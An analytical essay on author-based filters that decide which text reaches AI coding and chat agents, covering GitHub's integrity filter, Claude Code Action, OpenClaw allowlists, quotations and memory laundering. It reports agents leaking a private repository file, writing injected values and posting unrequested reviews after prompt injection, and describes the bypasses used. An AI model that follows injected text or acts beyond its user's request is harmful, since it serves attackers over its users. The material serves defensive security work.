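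Suppose someone steals Ana's account and posts malicious comments, and the company then blocks the account. The gateway removes the comments when the agent requests them, but when a preparatory script requests them, the filter lets them through because the account belongs to an organisation member with level 2. If the script saves them in a file that the agent reads, the blocked text reaches the model. A refusal label fails in the same way, so a team that relies on blocking or labels should remove the malicious comments or have its scripts check the lists too.

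The gap can also exclude text that the team wants. If Ana has approved Cy's issue with a label, the agent can fetch it, but a preparatory script whose minimum level is "approved" cannot.

This filter covers only requests made with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, and a team can switch it off. According to the documentation, GitHub's compiler, which turns a team's instructions into a runnable workflow, adds the filter when the workflow sets a minimum level. The automatic "approved" setting for public repositories takes effect later, when the workflow runs. A team that relies on the automatic setting may therefore have no filter on its preparatory steps. It can avoid this uncertainty by setting the minimum level in the workflow.

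### GitLost and the missing details

In Noma Security's GitLost test of July 2026, an issue in a public repository led an agentic workflow to publish a file from a private one. Levi describes the issue as a plausible request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. GitHub's safeguards were meant to prevent this, but after repeated attempts the researchers got past them with a small change in wording. The test exposed only a short file from the researchers' own private repository.

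It is hard to tell whether integrity filtering was active during Levi's test. *GitLost: GitHub Agent Prompt Injection* (2026), an analysis of the test published on the site MCP Directory, reproduces parts of the workflow's files. The settings the researchers wrote did not include a minimum level. The compiled version did contain an integrity filter, but its minimum was a variable to be filled in when the workflow ran, and the article does not report the value. The article still lists integrity filtering among the defences that the attack defeated, which these files do not establish.

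The accounts also do not establish how the issue's text reached the model. Levi says that the workflow read the title and body. The agent may have fetched them through the gateway, where the filter operates, or the workflow may have put them directly into the agent's first prompt, bypassing the filter.

The issue's author may also have ranked high enough to pass the filter. Levi presents the attacker as an outsider with no access and says a GitHub automation assigned the issue. MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. If they also posted it from the account of the repository's owner or a collaborator, the filter's rules would have admitted it at "approved".

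The remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the minimum was too low, a team can raise it. If the text came in through the first prompt, GitHub would have to check who wrote the triggering issue as well as who wrote the content the agent fetches later. If the issue came from a trusted account, the test didn't measure how the filter treats strangers. GitLost is therefore poor evidence about author gates, though it is good evidence that a model can be persuaded to leak data.

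The filter could not have protected the private file once the agent had accepted the request, because the filter ranks everything in a private repository as at least "approved" and commits on the default branch as "merged", the highest level. Restricting the workflow to its own repository or giving it a narrower token would have stopped the leak.

MCP Directory reports that several developers pointed out in the public discussion of the test that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. The wider access came from a token that the researchers had supplied, against GitHub's advice to grant as little access as possible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* likewise attributes the leak to excessive permissions combined with a safeguard that an attacker could get past with the right wording. MCP Directory replies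 that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some real organisations probably use one broad token because it is convenient.

Noma proposed adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added it when The Next Web reported on Levi's findings.

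## Establishing who the author is and what they may do

An author gate must establish who wrote a text (premise 1) and what that author may do now (premise 2). It can fail because the identity is false, the software looked up the wrong privilege, or something changed after the check. Researchers reported faults of all three kinds in 2026, some in the filters GitHub and Anthropic supply.

### Names, account numbers and forged authors

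A Telegram user has a display name, usually a username, and a permanent account number. Anyone can copy another user's display name. Usernames are unique, but people can change theirs, and someone else can then take the old one. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the assistant's Telegram allowlists therefore accept only account numbers. The setup program converts usernames to numbers. A username that ends up in the list anyway produces a warning and matches nobody, so it may lock out a friend but doesn't admit an impostor.

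Matrix is a chat network of independently run servers, and more than one server may have a user named "owner". OpenClaw therefore lists permitted Matrix senders by full address, such as `@owner:example.org`. It identifies rooms by ID or registered alias, and matches a room's ordinary name only if the operator turns on a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

Other OpenClaw settings identify senders less strictly. An operator can give particular senders in a group more tools than the rest, and can identify those senders by display name. If the rule names "Ana", anyone who can take that display name gets her tools. On Signal, an entry in the list of permitted senders can also be a group's ID, which matches every member of the group.

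Chat services and GitHub require people to log in before they post. But the author name and email address in a Git commit come from settings on the committer's computer, which the committer can edit. Cy can make a commit with Ana's name and address without using her account, and GitHub may display her as the author because it links commits to accounts by email address. GitHub authenticates the account that uploads the commit, but that account may belong to someone other than the named author.

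A cryptographic signature is better evidence. Ana signs the commit with a private key, and GitHub checks the signature against the public key in her account. If a commit is unsigned, a gate should rely on the account that uploaded or merged it.

The From line of an email is also text that the sender supplies. Mail systems use three standards to check it. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a signature made with the domain's key, and DMARC requires the domain in the From line to match one that passed either check. A pass is good evidence that the message came from the company's mail system, but that system still has to stop one employee from sending as another. An attacker can also register a domain that looks like the company's and pass every check for it. An email gate therefore has to confirm that the domain check passed and then compare the whole address with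 its allowlist.

### Author association and write permission

The author association, which GitHub's integrity filter mostly relies on, doesn't settle what a person may do in a repository. That depends on a role. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five of these, from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, and only the last three allow someone to push code. The two systems overlap less than their names suggest:

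| Author association | Meaning, as GitHub defines it | Right to push |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Owns the repository | Yes |
| Member | Belongs to the organisation that owns the repository | Depends on role |
| Collaborator | Has an invitation to collaborate on the repository | Depends on role |
| Contributor | Has committed to the repository before | Not implied |
| First-time contributor | Has not committed to the repository before | Not implied |
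| None | Has no association with the repository | Not implied |

An organisation member can lack write access. By default, members have only Read permission on the organisation's public repositories until someone grants them more, according to GitHub's *Setting base permissions for an organization*. In a large company, most members may have no more power over the calendar program than Cy. If the agent can change the program and the gate admits every member, premise 4 fails for all those members.

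*The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the cloud security company Wiz, nevertheless recommends an association check for AI tools that have no access control of their own. The check would accept comments from owners, members and collaborators. It is easy to add and far better than no check, but it is weaker than Wiz's standard for the makers of such tools, which is to block input from people without write access by default.

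The label can also understate what someone may do. The developer rwgk (2026) found that when people propose a change from a fork (their own copy of the repository), GitHub's event data labels them as contributors even if they have write permission. A gate that relied on this label would wrongly exclude them. Looking up the permission itself solves that problem, but rwgk noted a month later that GitHub can report "read" permission for any user on a public repository, so a gate that accepted any permission would admit everyone.

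Roles also affect endorsements. Someone with the Triage role can apply labels but cannot push code. If a team uses approval labels in Agentic Workflows, they can raise Cy's issue to "approved" for an agent that can change code.

Removing someone from an organisation doesn't always end their access. A deploy key belongs to a repository, not to a person, and GitHub warns that anyone who has the private half can still use it after leaving. If the key allows writing and no branch rule prevents it, a former employee could push text to the default branch, where the integrity filter ranks it highest.

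### Two faults in lockdown mode

Lockdown mode looks up each author's push access, and in 2026 this lookup had two separate faults.

dsyme, in *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens*, reported that the filter blocked everything on public repositories when the server used a typical automation token. To find out whether an author could push, the server requested the repository's list of collaborators. GitHub shows this list only to accounts with enough access of their own, and these tokens got an empty one. The server then treated every author as a stranger. In the calendar thread it would have withheld Ana's comment as well as Cy's issue. Bots never appear in the list, so the server blocked pull requests from Dependabot even when it had a stronger token.

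This fault wrongly excluded text because the server treated authors as having no permission when the token could not read their permissions. GitHub replaced the list with a direct lookup of the author's permission level, which dsyme had already seen work with automation tokens. It also added its own automation account to the list of trusted bots.

The security company Aikido warns that versions before 1.0.3 could also have let malicious users past the filter, because the old code could incorrectly determine push access or whether a repository was private. Aikido gives no example, and dsyme describes only excessive blocking, so it is possible but unproven that the filter let in users it should have blocked. Excessive blocking also harms security, because a team whose agent can read nothing will probably turn the filter off.

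The other fault, which affected servers that handled several users over the web, could wrongly admit text as well as wrongly exclude it. These servers cached the results of permission lookups to avoid repeating them. According to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a server set up its cache with the credentials of the first user to connect, then used them for everyone's checks.

Lockdown mode lets an agent read text that its own user wrote. But a shared server stored the first user who connected and compared every author with that user. If Cy connected first, the server would pass Cy's issue to Ana's agent and withhold Ben's own comment from Ben's agent. The server also used the first user's token to check push access, so it could wrongly report that an author had or lacked it. Once that token expired, every check returned an error until someone restarted the server.

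kerobbi (2026), in *Lockdown mode*, the change that fixed the fault, describes a narrower problem, in which only the first user's identity carried over and each request still used its own token. The code in the advisory supports the broader account, since it discards the connection of every later user. Both accounts include the confusion of identities, which is enough to admit a stranger's text.

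The server failed to ensure that each check used the identity and credentials of the person whose agent made the request. It now creates a separate checker for each request and shares only information that doesn't depend on the user. OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) rates the fault as medium severity and lists 1.1.2 as the first fixed version.

### When any GitHub App counted as trusted

Anthropic's Claude Code Action uses trigger authorization, which by default lets only people with write access start a run. When someone starts a run by opening an issue, that person also supplies the text the agent reads, so the check must also serve as an author gate.

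In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) reports that this check had an exception for GitHub Apps, programs that act on GitHub under their own accounts. The check passed any account whose name ended in the suffix for bots, without looking up its permissions. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it, so passing the check did not mean that an administrator had let the app in.

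The action did not check whether the app itself had permission on the repository, so text from outsiders could reach an agent that, by default, could change code. The flaw also affected the action's own repository, through which an attacker could have reached every project that uses the action. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January 2026, and the action now rejects apps by default.

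Operators can still list apps that may start a run. Wiz found that the action compared only the app's name with the list, so an attacker could register an app under a listed name that nobody had taken.

Wiz also describes a weakness in workflows that trusted Dependabot. An outsider could prompt Dependabot to act on the outsider's own pull request, and GitHub then correctly recorded Dependabot as the account behind the event, even though the outsider had written the text. A gate therefore has to check who wrote each text, which may not be the account that caused the latest event. OpenAI's Codex action had a similar exception for bots, so OpenAI removed Dependabot from its trusted accounts and added a setting for naming individual bots. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that permitted bots don't need write access.

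### Changes after the check

A filter can identify the author correctly and still let through an attacker's words if the attacker changes the text after the check but before the agent reads it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

RyotaK found an example in Claude Code Action. On GitHub, permission to edit issues includes issues that other people wrote. An attacker who obtained a token with this permission could rewrite a maintainer's issue after the maintainer posted it but before the agent fetched it. The issue still listed the maintainer as its author, so it passed the permission check. Attackers could obtain such a token because Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent and gave it permission to edit issues. Attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, another coding agent, in February 2026.

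Anthropic's *Claude Code Action* ignores issues and comments that someone edited after the event that triggered the run. According to a change note, the purpose is to use comments only in their final state before that event.

Jha later reported a flaw in the cut-off in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. The flaw affected runs that start when a maintainer puts a certain label on an issue. The action identified the maintainer from GitHub's notice of that event and correctly confirmed write access. But it took the cut-off time from the latest event with the same label in the issue's current history, whoever had caused it. A collaborator with the Triage role, who was not allowed to start the run, could therefore make the cut-off later and get a newer comment into the run.

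In Jha's test, the maintainer asked Claude to copy a release approval value from the comments into a file. The collaborator's comment contained only a value, so there was no hostile instruction for a model or a wording filter to recognise. When the cut-off moved, Claude wrote the value into the file and pushed it to a test repository. The value never reached Claude when the cut-off stayed at the maintainer's event. Each case gave the same result in all three runs.

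The software did not require the permission check and the cut-off to belong to the same event. Jha recommends carrying one event identifier through the whole run. If the software has to search the history, it should at least require the same actor, ignore events after the original notice arrived, and stop if more than one event fits. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, but by 24 August 2026 it had not confirmed a fixed version. Filtering the comments by author would presumably have stopped this attack even with the wrong cut-off, if the filter had required write access, which the collaborator didn't have.

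### How often the check is missing

These faults affected products that at least tried to check permissions. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how many GitHub actions try to do so. An action is a reusable component that a project can add to its automated jobs. The researchers collected actions from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace and from keyword searches, and used a language model to classify the 1,033 whose description files they could analyse. In a sample of 100, the model's answers matched those of two human reviewers for 95.9 per cent of the fields.

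Only 21 of the 1,033 actions, or 2 per cent, had explicit controls on who could call them. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 301 of the actions don't use a language model, and because Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions, which both have such controls, appear in about 43 per cent of the workflows the researchers collected. The other eight of the ten most widely used actions have no such controls.

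To find actual flaws, the researchers built a program called TaintAWI and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It traces text that outsiders can write, such as an issue's title, into a model's prompt, and the model's output into later commands. It discards paths that an effective permission check blocks. TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, 343 of them previously unknown. Maintainers had responded to 26 reports and accepted or fixed 24.

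Before accounting for permission checks, the program found 881 workflows with a path from an outsider's text. A check blocked the path in 362 of them. Most of this protection came from the makers of actions, whose built-in checks covered 335 of the 362 workflows. The workflow's author had added a check in 56 (some had both).

GitHub's `ai-inference`, which has no control on callers, appears in 795 workflows and accounts for 393 of the confirmed flaws, while Claude Code Action appears in 5,212 and accounts for 13. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people use the two actions for different jobs. Some of the flaws also probably come from a shared template, since seven of the 26 cases that drew a response were in files called `summary.yml`. Still, the difference between the actions also suggests that a default check on callers prevents many flaws that workflow authors would otherwise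 leave in place.

However, the study measured whether a workflow had a suitable check, and did not test the check's code. Such a check can still admit outsiders, as the exception for GitHub Apps shows.

### What a gate has to establish

Suppose event e starts a run at time t. A sound gate admits item i only if all of the following hold:

- The platform has authenticated the account that wrote i, and the gate identifies the account by a permanent number.
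- The account's current permission on this repository gives L(i) ≥ m.
- The text is the version that existed at t.
- Every lookup needed for these checks has returned a definite answer.

The gate has to use the same record of e to get both t and the identity of whoever started the run. If it reconstructs either from a history that other people can add to, it risks repeating the error Jha found.

A simple way to reconcile using current permissions with keeping the text fixed during a long run is to let later permission changes remove text but never add any. If Ana loses her access an hour into the run, the gate stops supplying her comments, but if Ben gains access, the gate doesn't supply his until the next run. In OpenClaw, by contrast, an admitted message keeps the rules that applied when it arrived, even if the operator then removes the sender from the allowlist. This matters little for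 a chat reply that takes seconds, but more for a coding agent that works through the night.

Fixing the text at t also affects how the agent should fetch it. Wang and colleagues advise workflow authors to give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the contents with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent then reads whatever the issue contains when the command runs. The command would have to return the version from t, or nothing if someone has edited the issue since.

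When a lookup fails, the gate has to exclude the text, because an attacker may be able to cause the failure. It should also report the failure separately from an ordinary refusal. With the empty collaborator list, an operator saw the same message for Ana's text as for Cy's and had no sign that the lookup was broken.

These rules make an agent slower to take correction. If Ana notices the helper package after the run has begun and posts a warning, the agent won't see it, so she has to stop the run and start another.

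## Quoted, forwarded and threaded text

An author gate looks up one author per item, but an item can contain several people's words. Premise 3, that the words in an item are the author's own, fails whenever someone with the required privilege quotes, forwards or pastes a stranger's text. The gate's options then depend largely on whether the platform still has a record of who wrote the original.

### Four ways in

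When Ana mentions an assistant in a chat thread, the assistant's software usually fetches the earlier messages so that the model can follow the conversation. The chat service returns each message as a separate record with its own sender, so the software can leave out Cy's earlier message and still include Ana's.

A reply can also embed the message it answers. In most chat apps, the reply points to the original, so software can look up the original's author. Mail programs instead copy the earlier message into the new one, and GitHub's quote function copies a passage into the comment box with a `>` in front of each line. Ana can edit either copy before she sends it, and only the wording connects it to Cy.

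Forwarding varies most between services. Telegram normally passes on the original sender's account, but if the sender has hidden it, recipients get only a display name. WhatsApp marks a message as forwarded without disclosing who wrote it. Someone who forwards an email usually sends the old text under a few header lines, and can change any of it. They can instead attach the original message as a file, which keeps the sending domain's DKIM signature. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) explains that a signature is equally good evidence of who sent a message even if the message arrives from an untrusted place. Software can therefore check the attached email's domain without trusting the person who forwarded it.

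Finally, Ana can paste Cy's sentence into her own message. The platform then records only Ana as the author of that text.

### One chat under three settings

OpenClaw's setting for supplemental context has three values. With "all", the default, the assistant receives this context as the chat service supplied it. With "allowlist", it receives only the parts whose senders are on the allowlist. With "allowlist_quote", it receives what "allowlist" permits, plus the message that the request explicitly quotes or replies to, whoever wrote it.

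Suppose the calendar team has an OpenClaw assistant in a Discord channel. Its allowlist includes Ana but not Ben or Cy. Cy reports the crash and suggests the helper package in the same message. Ben posts his fix, and Ana writes that she can reproduce the crash. She then replies to Cy's message, mentions the assistant and asks, "Can you fix this?"

| Text | "all" | "allowlist" | "allowlist_quote" |
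|---|---|---|---|
| Cy's report, which Ana's request replies to | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Ben's fix | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Ana's earlier message | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Ana's request | Kept | Kept | Kept |

With "allowlist", the assistant receives a request to fix "this" but no description of the problem. With "allowlist_quote", it receives the description and the helper package suggestion, but not Ben's fix. No setting lets in the crash report and the fix while keeping out the helper package, because the filter works on whole messages.

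The setting doesn't affect which tools the assistant may use. OpenClaw selects those based on who made the request, regardless of who else wrote text in the prompt. If Ana is allowed to have the assistant run commands, then under "all" or "allowlist_quote" the model reads Cy's suggestion while it can install the package.

Cy's message may reach the assistant even if Ana doesn't reply to it. In groups where the assistant answers only when someone mentions it, OpenClaw stores the messages it skips and supplies them as context later. With the "all" setting, a message Cy posts on Monday could presumably be in the context when Ana asks about something unrelated on Tuesday. An operator can limit this history or set it to zero.

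### Thread text that got past the allowlist

In spring 2026, OpenClaw fixed three faults that let thread or reply text from senders not on the allowlist reach the model. GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the advisory on Slack, describes the first. When someone on the allowlist replied in a thread, OpenClaw checked that person, then fetched the thread's opening message and history through Slack's API without checking their senders against the allowlist. Slack had supplied the senders' identities, so OpenClaw could have left out messages from anyone not on the list.

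GitHub's Matrix advisory, also titled *OpenClaw* (2026), describes the same omission for the first message of a thread and for messages that someone replies to. GitHub's Microsoft Teams advisory, which has the same title, describes it for thread history. The research group AntAISecurityLab reported all three.

The advisories and vulnerability databases rate the faults on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Two versions of the scale are in use, and they give different impressions:

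| Service | Text that got past the allowlist | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3 | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Opening message and thread history | 2.3 (low) | 5.4 (medium) | 2026.4.2 |
| Matrix | Opening message and replied-to messages | 2.3 (low) | 5.4 (medium) | 2026.3.31 |
| Microsoft Teams | Thread history | 2.3 (low) or 5.3 (medium) | 5.4 (medium) | 2026.3.31 |

The lower figure for Slack comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) and the higher from CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41376* (2026) gives both figures for Matrix. OpenClaw's maintainers rated the Matrix and Teams faults as medium, although GitHub labels both advisories low.

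The Teams fault has two scores even on the newer scale. GitHub's advisory gives it 2.3, on the assumption that an attack needs particular conditions and some ordinary action by another user. OSV's *CVE-2026-41365* (2026) gives it 5.3, on the assumption that an attack needs only a basic account. GitHub's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026), since withdrawn, also gives it 5.3, along with 5.4 on the older scale. The assumptions behind the lower score fit the fault better, because the attacker has to wait for someone on the allowlist to use the thread.

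Some of the descriptions also get the direction of the attack wrong. NVD's *CVE-2026-41376* (2026), the US government's entry on the Matrix fault, says that attackers can fetch messages that the allowlist should have filtered, which would be a breach of confidentiality. The fault is a failure of integrity, because the harm comes from the agent reading messages that the attacker wrote. OSV's entry on Slack correctly describes attackers injecting messages into the model's context.

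### A bypass or a missing precaution

OpenClaw's documentation treats such cases as less serious than the advisories do. If a report shows only that the model can see quoted or historical text from people not on the allowlist, the documentation classes it as a "hardening" finding, a suggestion for making a setup stricter. To count as a security flaw, the report must show that someone crossed a trust boundary. But the Slack advisory calls the fault "a sender-access-control bypass", though it adds that the fault did not directly bypass the channel's authorization.

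There is a reasonable case for the milder view. The allowlist determines who can start the assistant, and Cy still couldn't. An assistant in a group chat will normally read things that strangers wrote, as it does when it opens a web page, and it can read a message without obeying it. Cy's message can do damage only if the model follows its suggestion and the assistant has a tool that can carry it out. Removing half the messages also makes a conversation hard to follow, and operators who still prefer to filter them can choose "allowlist".

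The argument for calling it a bypass is that most operators who leave Cy off the allowlist probably mean that Cy should not influence the assistant, and a thread gives Cy that influence anyway. Because the assistant has Ana's tools in that thread, Cy can also affect actions that Cy's own messages could not have started. The allowlist appears to cover this, so the operator would have no reason to look for a second setting. OpenClaw's *Security* even tells operators that they are "in good shape" if they keep the defaults, and "all" is one of them.

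I would judge this by which rule the operator had chosen rather than by severity score. If the setting is "all", the software does what the documentation describes, and the problem is a permissive default. If the setting is "allowlist" and Cy's text still reaches the model, the software has broken an explicit rule, whether or not the model does anything harmful with the text. The advisories don't mention the setting, and the default is still "all", so operators who installed the fixed versions should check it.

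### What a quotation establishes

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem in the early 1990s, when a server often received a request from one machine on behalf of a user at another. Lampson and colleagues built a logic around the expression "A says s", where A is a principal and s is a statement or request. They write A | B for "A quoting B" and define it by

(A | B) says s ≡ A says (B says s)

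They add that B may never have said s, because A could be mistaken or lying.

Suppose Ana quotes Cy's instruction "install the helper package" in a GitHub comment, and call that instruction s. Once GitHub has authenticated Ana's comment, a system that recognises the quotation can infer that Ana says (Cy says s). It can't infer from this that Ana says s, because she may be quoting Cy to agree, to ask a colleague's opinion or to warn everyone against it.

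Getting from the quotation to s takes two separate decisions about trust. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, write "A controls s" for the rule that if A says s, the system accepts s. An access control list is then a list of such rules. For Ana's comment, the reasoning would go as follows:

1. Ana says (Cy says s). This comes from the comment.
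2. Ana controls (Cy says s). The system trusts Ana to report Cy's words correctly.
3. Therefore Cy says s.
4. Cy controls s. The system trusts Cy on what to install.
5. Therefore s.

If the gate's minimum level is 2, nothing justifies step 4, so the reasoning stops at step 3. Trusting Ana completely as a reporter doesn't help, because that only establishes that Cy made the suggestion.

Ana's privileges can also apply to s if she endorses what Cy said. Suppose she adds, "Cy is right about the package." In the logic, this is a second statement, separate from her quotation of Cy, that if Cy says s, then s. An axiom from Lampson and colleagues lets the system combine her two statements and conclude that Ana says s.

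The logic also covers quotations in the other direction. If Cy writes, "Ana says we can skip the tests," the system records (Cy | Ana) says s, which is no evidence that Ana agreed. Abadi and colleagues reserve "B for A" for when A has delegated authority to B, normally with a signed certificate. A server may accept requests from B quoting A without a certificate, but only if its access list allows it.

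Later policy languages built the distinction into their design. When a statement arrives from another system, Binder automatically records it as something the sender's key "says". *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002) explains that the statement has no effect until a local rule accepts it. If the personnel department tells a company server that John Smith is an employee, the server does nothing with this unless it has a rule for trusting that department about employees.

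Gurevich and Neeman's *DKAL* gives the example of Alice, who buys an article from an online shop. When the shop tells her that she may download it, she learns only that the shop said so. She can conclude that she may download it once the publisher, whom she trusts on this, confirms that the shop is entitled to decide. In another example, a server checks signatures on certificates, and the shop trusts it to report who said what but not to decide who gets a discount. A gate should place roughly the same trust in software that carries messages.

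### Why a label inside the context is not enough

Binder's inert statements stay inert because the software that makes the decision applies fixed rules to them. A language model has no comparable rules, and any text in its context can affect the output, even if a harness puts "Cy says" in front of every sentence by Cy.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested labels of this kind on agents that choose between two competing software packages. In each of 72 test cases, the description of one package contained a false claim about the other, and the agent chose the package with the false claim every time. When they presented every description as the words of its own publisher, the agent repeated the attribution but still reasoned from the claim and made the wrong choice in all 72 cases. With their strongest form of labelling, 4.2 per cent of the attacks still worked, but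 it disturbed honest choices more than deleting the suspect sentence did.

The texts in this experiment were factual claims, and a model may be better at disregarding a labelled command. Still, the model failed even though it clearly had the information about who was speaking. An author gate avoids this problem by filtering text by its attributed author before the model reads any of it.

### Three policies for Ana's comment

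In the calendar thread on GitHub, Ana's comment quotes Cy's sentence about the helper package and adds her own instruction to run only the date tests. Ana has level 2 and Cy has level 0. Suppose for now that the gate can identify Cy's words. It then needs a rule for the quoted part.

The simplest rule is to trust the carrier and give everything in Ana's comment her level. An agent at m = 2 then receives both sentences, and the helper package suggestion counts as Ana's. GitHub's published rules for integrity filtering in effect do this, since they give a comment one level based on its author. But the system loses Cy's authorship of the quoted text. If the team later blocks Cy, the gate will remove Cy's issue but not the copy in Ana's comment. The gate will also admit the sentence if Ana quoted it under the words "Please don't do this", and the agent's safety will then depend on the model understanding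 that she objects to the suggestion.

Another rule gives the quotation the lower of the two levels:

L(quotation) = min(L(Ana), L(Cy)) = min(2, 0) = 0

The agent receives Ana's instruction about the tests without the suggestion. The formula also works when Cy quotes Ana, because a quotation that Cy invented would get Cy's level. However, Ana's comment may not make sense without the text she quoted. If she had quoted the crash report and written "Fix this first", the agent would get only those three words.

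Missing text can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. DeTreville points out that withholding a statement from a Binder program never makes it grant more access, because extra statements can only lead it to accept more. Agents don't have this guarantee. If Ana quotes a warning from Ben that the helper package is malware and adds "Agreed", the gate deletes the warning and leaves "Agreed". The software could at least insert a note that Ana quoted someone below the minimum level, so that the agent can ask her what she meant.

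Under the third policy, quoting counts as an endorsement, so Ana's quote raises Cy's original message to level 2. OpenClaw's "allowlist_quote" has a similar effect for a single request. The agent sees the same words from Ana's comment as when the gate trusts the carrier, but the system still records Cy as the author of the quoted words, so a later block on Cy can take effect. But the agent may now read all of Cy's message when Ana quoted only one sentence.

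Under this policy, people also can't quote a passage without approving it, even though reviewers constantly quote passages to object to them. Ana would have to remember that quoting a passage in this repository lets it through the filter, and she would probably stop quoting the texts that most need discussion.

For an agent that can change code, the lower of the two levels seems the best default, as long as Ana has another way to approve Cy's message, such as a label. She can then quote Cy freely without approving the message by accident. For an agent that only answers questions about public issues, trusting the carrier may be good enough.

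### Text pasted by hand

All three policies depend on the gate identifying where a quotation starts and who wrote it. If Ana pastes Cy's sentence into her comment as ordinary text, the gate has no second author to look up. In the notation of the logic, it records that Ana says s. Cy's sentence then gets in under every policy, because the carrier's level is 2, the lower of the known levels is also 2, and there is no separate message to endorse.

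Ana may not agree with the sentence, or even have read it. Programmers routinely paste hundreds of lines of error output into a bug report, and that output often includes file names, form entries or web addresses that strangers chose.

On GitHub, a gate could treat every line that starts with `>` as a quotation by an unknown author and give it level 0. This would catch marked quotations, but it would also exclude Ana's quotations of herself and her colleagues. It would miss quotations whose marks someone had deleted, which people often do just to tidy the text.

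Software could instead compare Ana's comment with the messages the gate has excluded. That would find an exact copy of Cy's sentence from the same thread, but it would miss a sentence Cy had sent by email or one Ana had reworded. A model that rewords Cy's message can cause the same loss, even if nobody pastes anything.

Strict gates make hand-pasting more common. When an agent can't read Ben's fix, the quickest remedy is for Ana to paste it into her own comment, which leaves no record that Ben wrote it. If the team does this with every useful report from outside, the gate's records will list only trusted authors even though the agent regularly reads text written by strangers. A button that lets Ana admit the original message would be just as quick and would preserve the record of who wrote it.

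### Bots that carry other people's text

Dependency-update bots routinely copy text from outsiders. When Dependabot proposes a newer version of a library, its pull request description normally includes release notes, changelog entries and recent commit messages from the library's repository. GitHub's integrity filter gives items by trusted bots level 2. In the calendar example, an agent at m = 2 therefore reads whatever the date library's maintainers put in their release notes, even though they have no privileges in the calendar repository.

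The original author may be another step away. GitHub can generate release notes automatically from the titles of merged pull requests. A contributor to the date library could write a title that goes into its release notes and from there into Dependabot's description. In the logic, the calendar agent would be reading

(Dependabot | library maintainer | contributor) says s

and the filter looks only at the first name. The library's maintainer did accept the contributor's pull request, but probably without considering how its title might affect an agent in someone else's project.

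The library's release notes can add to the risk from its maintainers, even though their code will run inside the calendar program anyway. The code runs there only after Ana has merged the update, but the agent reads the notes before that and may be the one reviewing the update. A sentence saying that the new version needs no further tests could weaken the check that is supposed to catch malicious code.

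No outsider has to trigger Dependabot here, unlike in the attack that Wiz described. The bot is working as its developers intended, GitHub has identified it correctly, and nobody has tampered with its account, so a stricter identity check would make no difference.

Other bots post even less text of their own. A support bot may turn each customer email into an issue, and an error-tracking bot may post messages that include whatever a user typed into a form. Some teams use a bridge that reposts one chat service's messages in another under a single bot account. Adding any of these bots to a list of trusted authors lets in text from everyone whose words the bot reposts.

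A better rule would trust a bot only on the facts it establishes itself. "Controls" in Abadi and colleagues' logic applies to particular statements, so a system can trust Dependabot on which library it proposes to update and to which version, without trusting anything in the release notes. The gate could pass on the library's name, the two version numbers and the changed files, and give the rest of the description level 0. Renovate, another dependency-update bot, lets teams leave out release notes.

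That makes the reviewing agent's work harder, because maintainers use release notes to announce that they have removed or changed a function. Without the notes, the agent would have to discover from the code or a failed test that the calendar program still uses that function.

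## Summaries and stored memory

A model summarises a thread in new words, so software can't trace the text to its source by looking for an exact copy, as it sometimes can with pasted text. The software usually records the agent or its user as the summary's author. If the summary goes into long-term memory, it can affect tasks weeks later.

Provenance is the record of where a text came from and who wrote it. Provenance laundering is rewriting or reposting text in a way that makes it appear to come from a more trusted source. Attackers can do this deliberately, but it also happens when a model shortens its notes.

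### From a web page to a habit

Many assistants have a memory. After a task, a model condenses what happened into short notes, and software retrieves the relevant notes when a later task begins. Suppose Ana asks her assistant why the calendar program crashes, and the assistant reads a web page that recommends the helper package. The recommendation could then change as follows:

| Stage | Text or action | Apparent source |
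|---|---|---|
| Web page | "Install the helper package before running the tests." | A stranger's website |
| Summary of the task | "The fix is to install the helper package before testing." | The agent's research |
| Stored memory | "Ana's team installs the helper package before testing." | Ana's past behaviour |
| Later task | Ana asks for a new test machine, and the agent installs the package on it. | Ana's own habit |

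Each change is small, and a wording filter would not flag any of the sentences. An author gate could have kept the page out of the original task, but Ana wanted the assistant to search the web. In the later task, a gate can help only if the memory is still labeled with the page's integrity level.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues give a similar example in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). A web page contains an instruction for agents to resume "workflow PM-A011" when they set up monitors, and the model that writes the memory stores this as one of the user's own workflows. In a trace from the researchers' test server, a memory of this kind led the agent to post a review the user had not requested.

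### How often memories lose their source

Xu and colleagues split each test into two tasks. In Task A, the agent reads text that an attacker controls, such as a web page or an email, and a model turns it into a memory. In Task B, the agent retrieves the memory and may carry out a high-risk action, such as a purchase or a password change. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the action without the user's authorisation. The tests also include high-risk actions that the user has confirmed, so a defence that blocks everything does badly.

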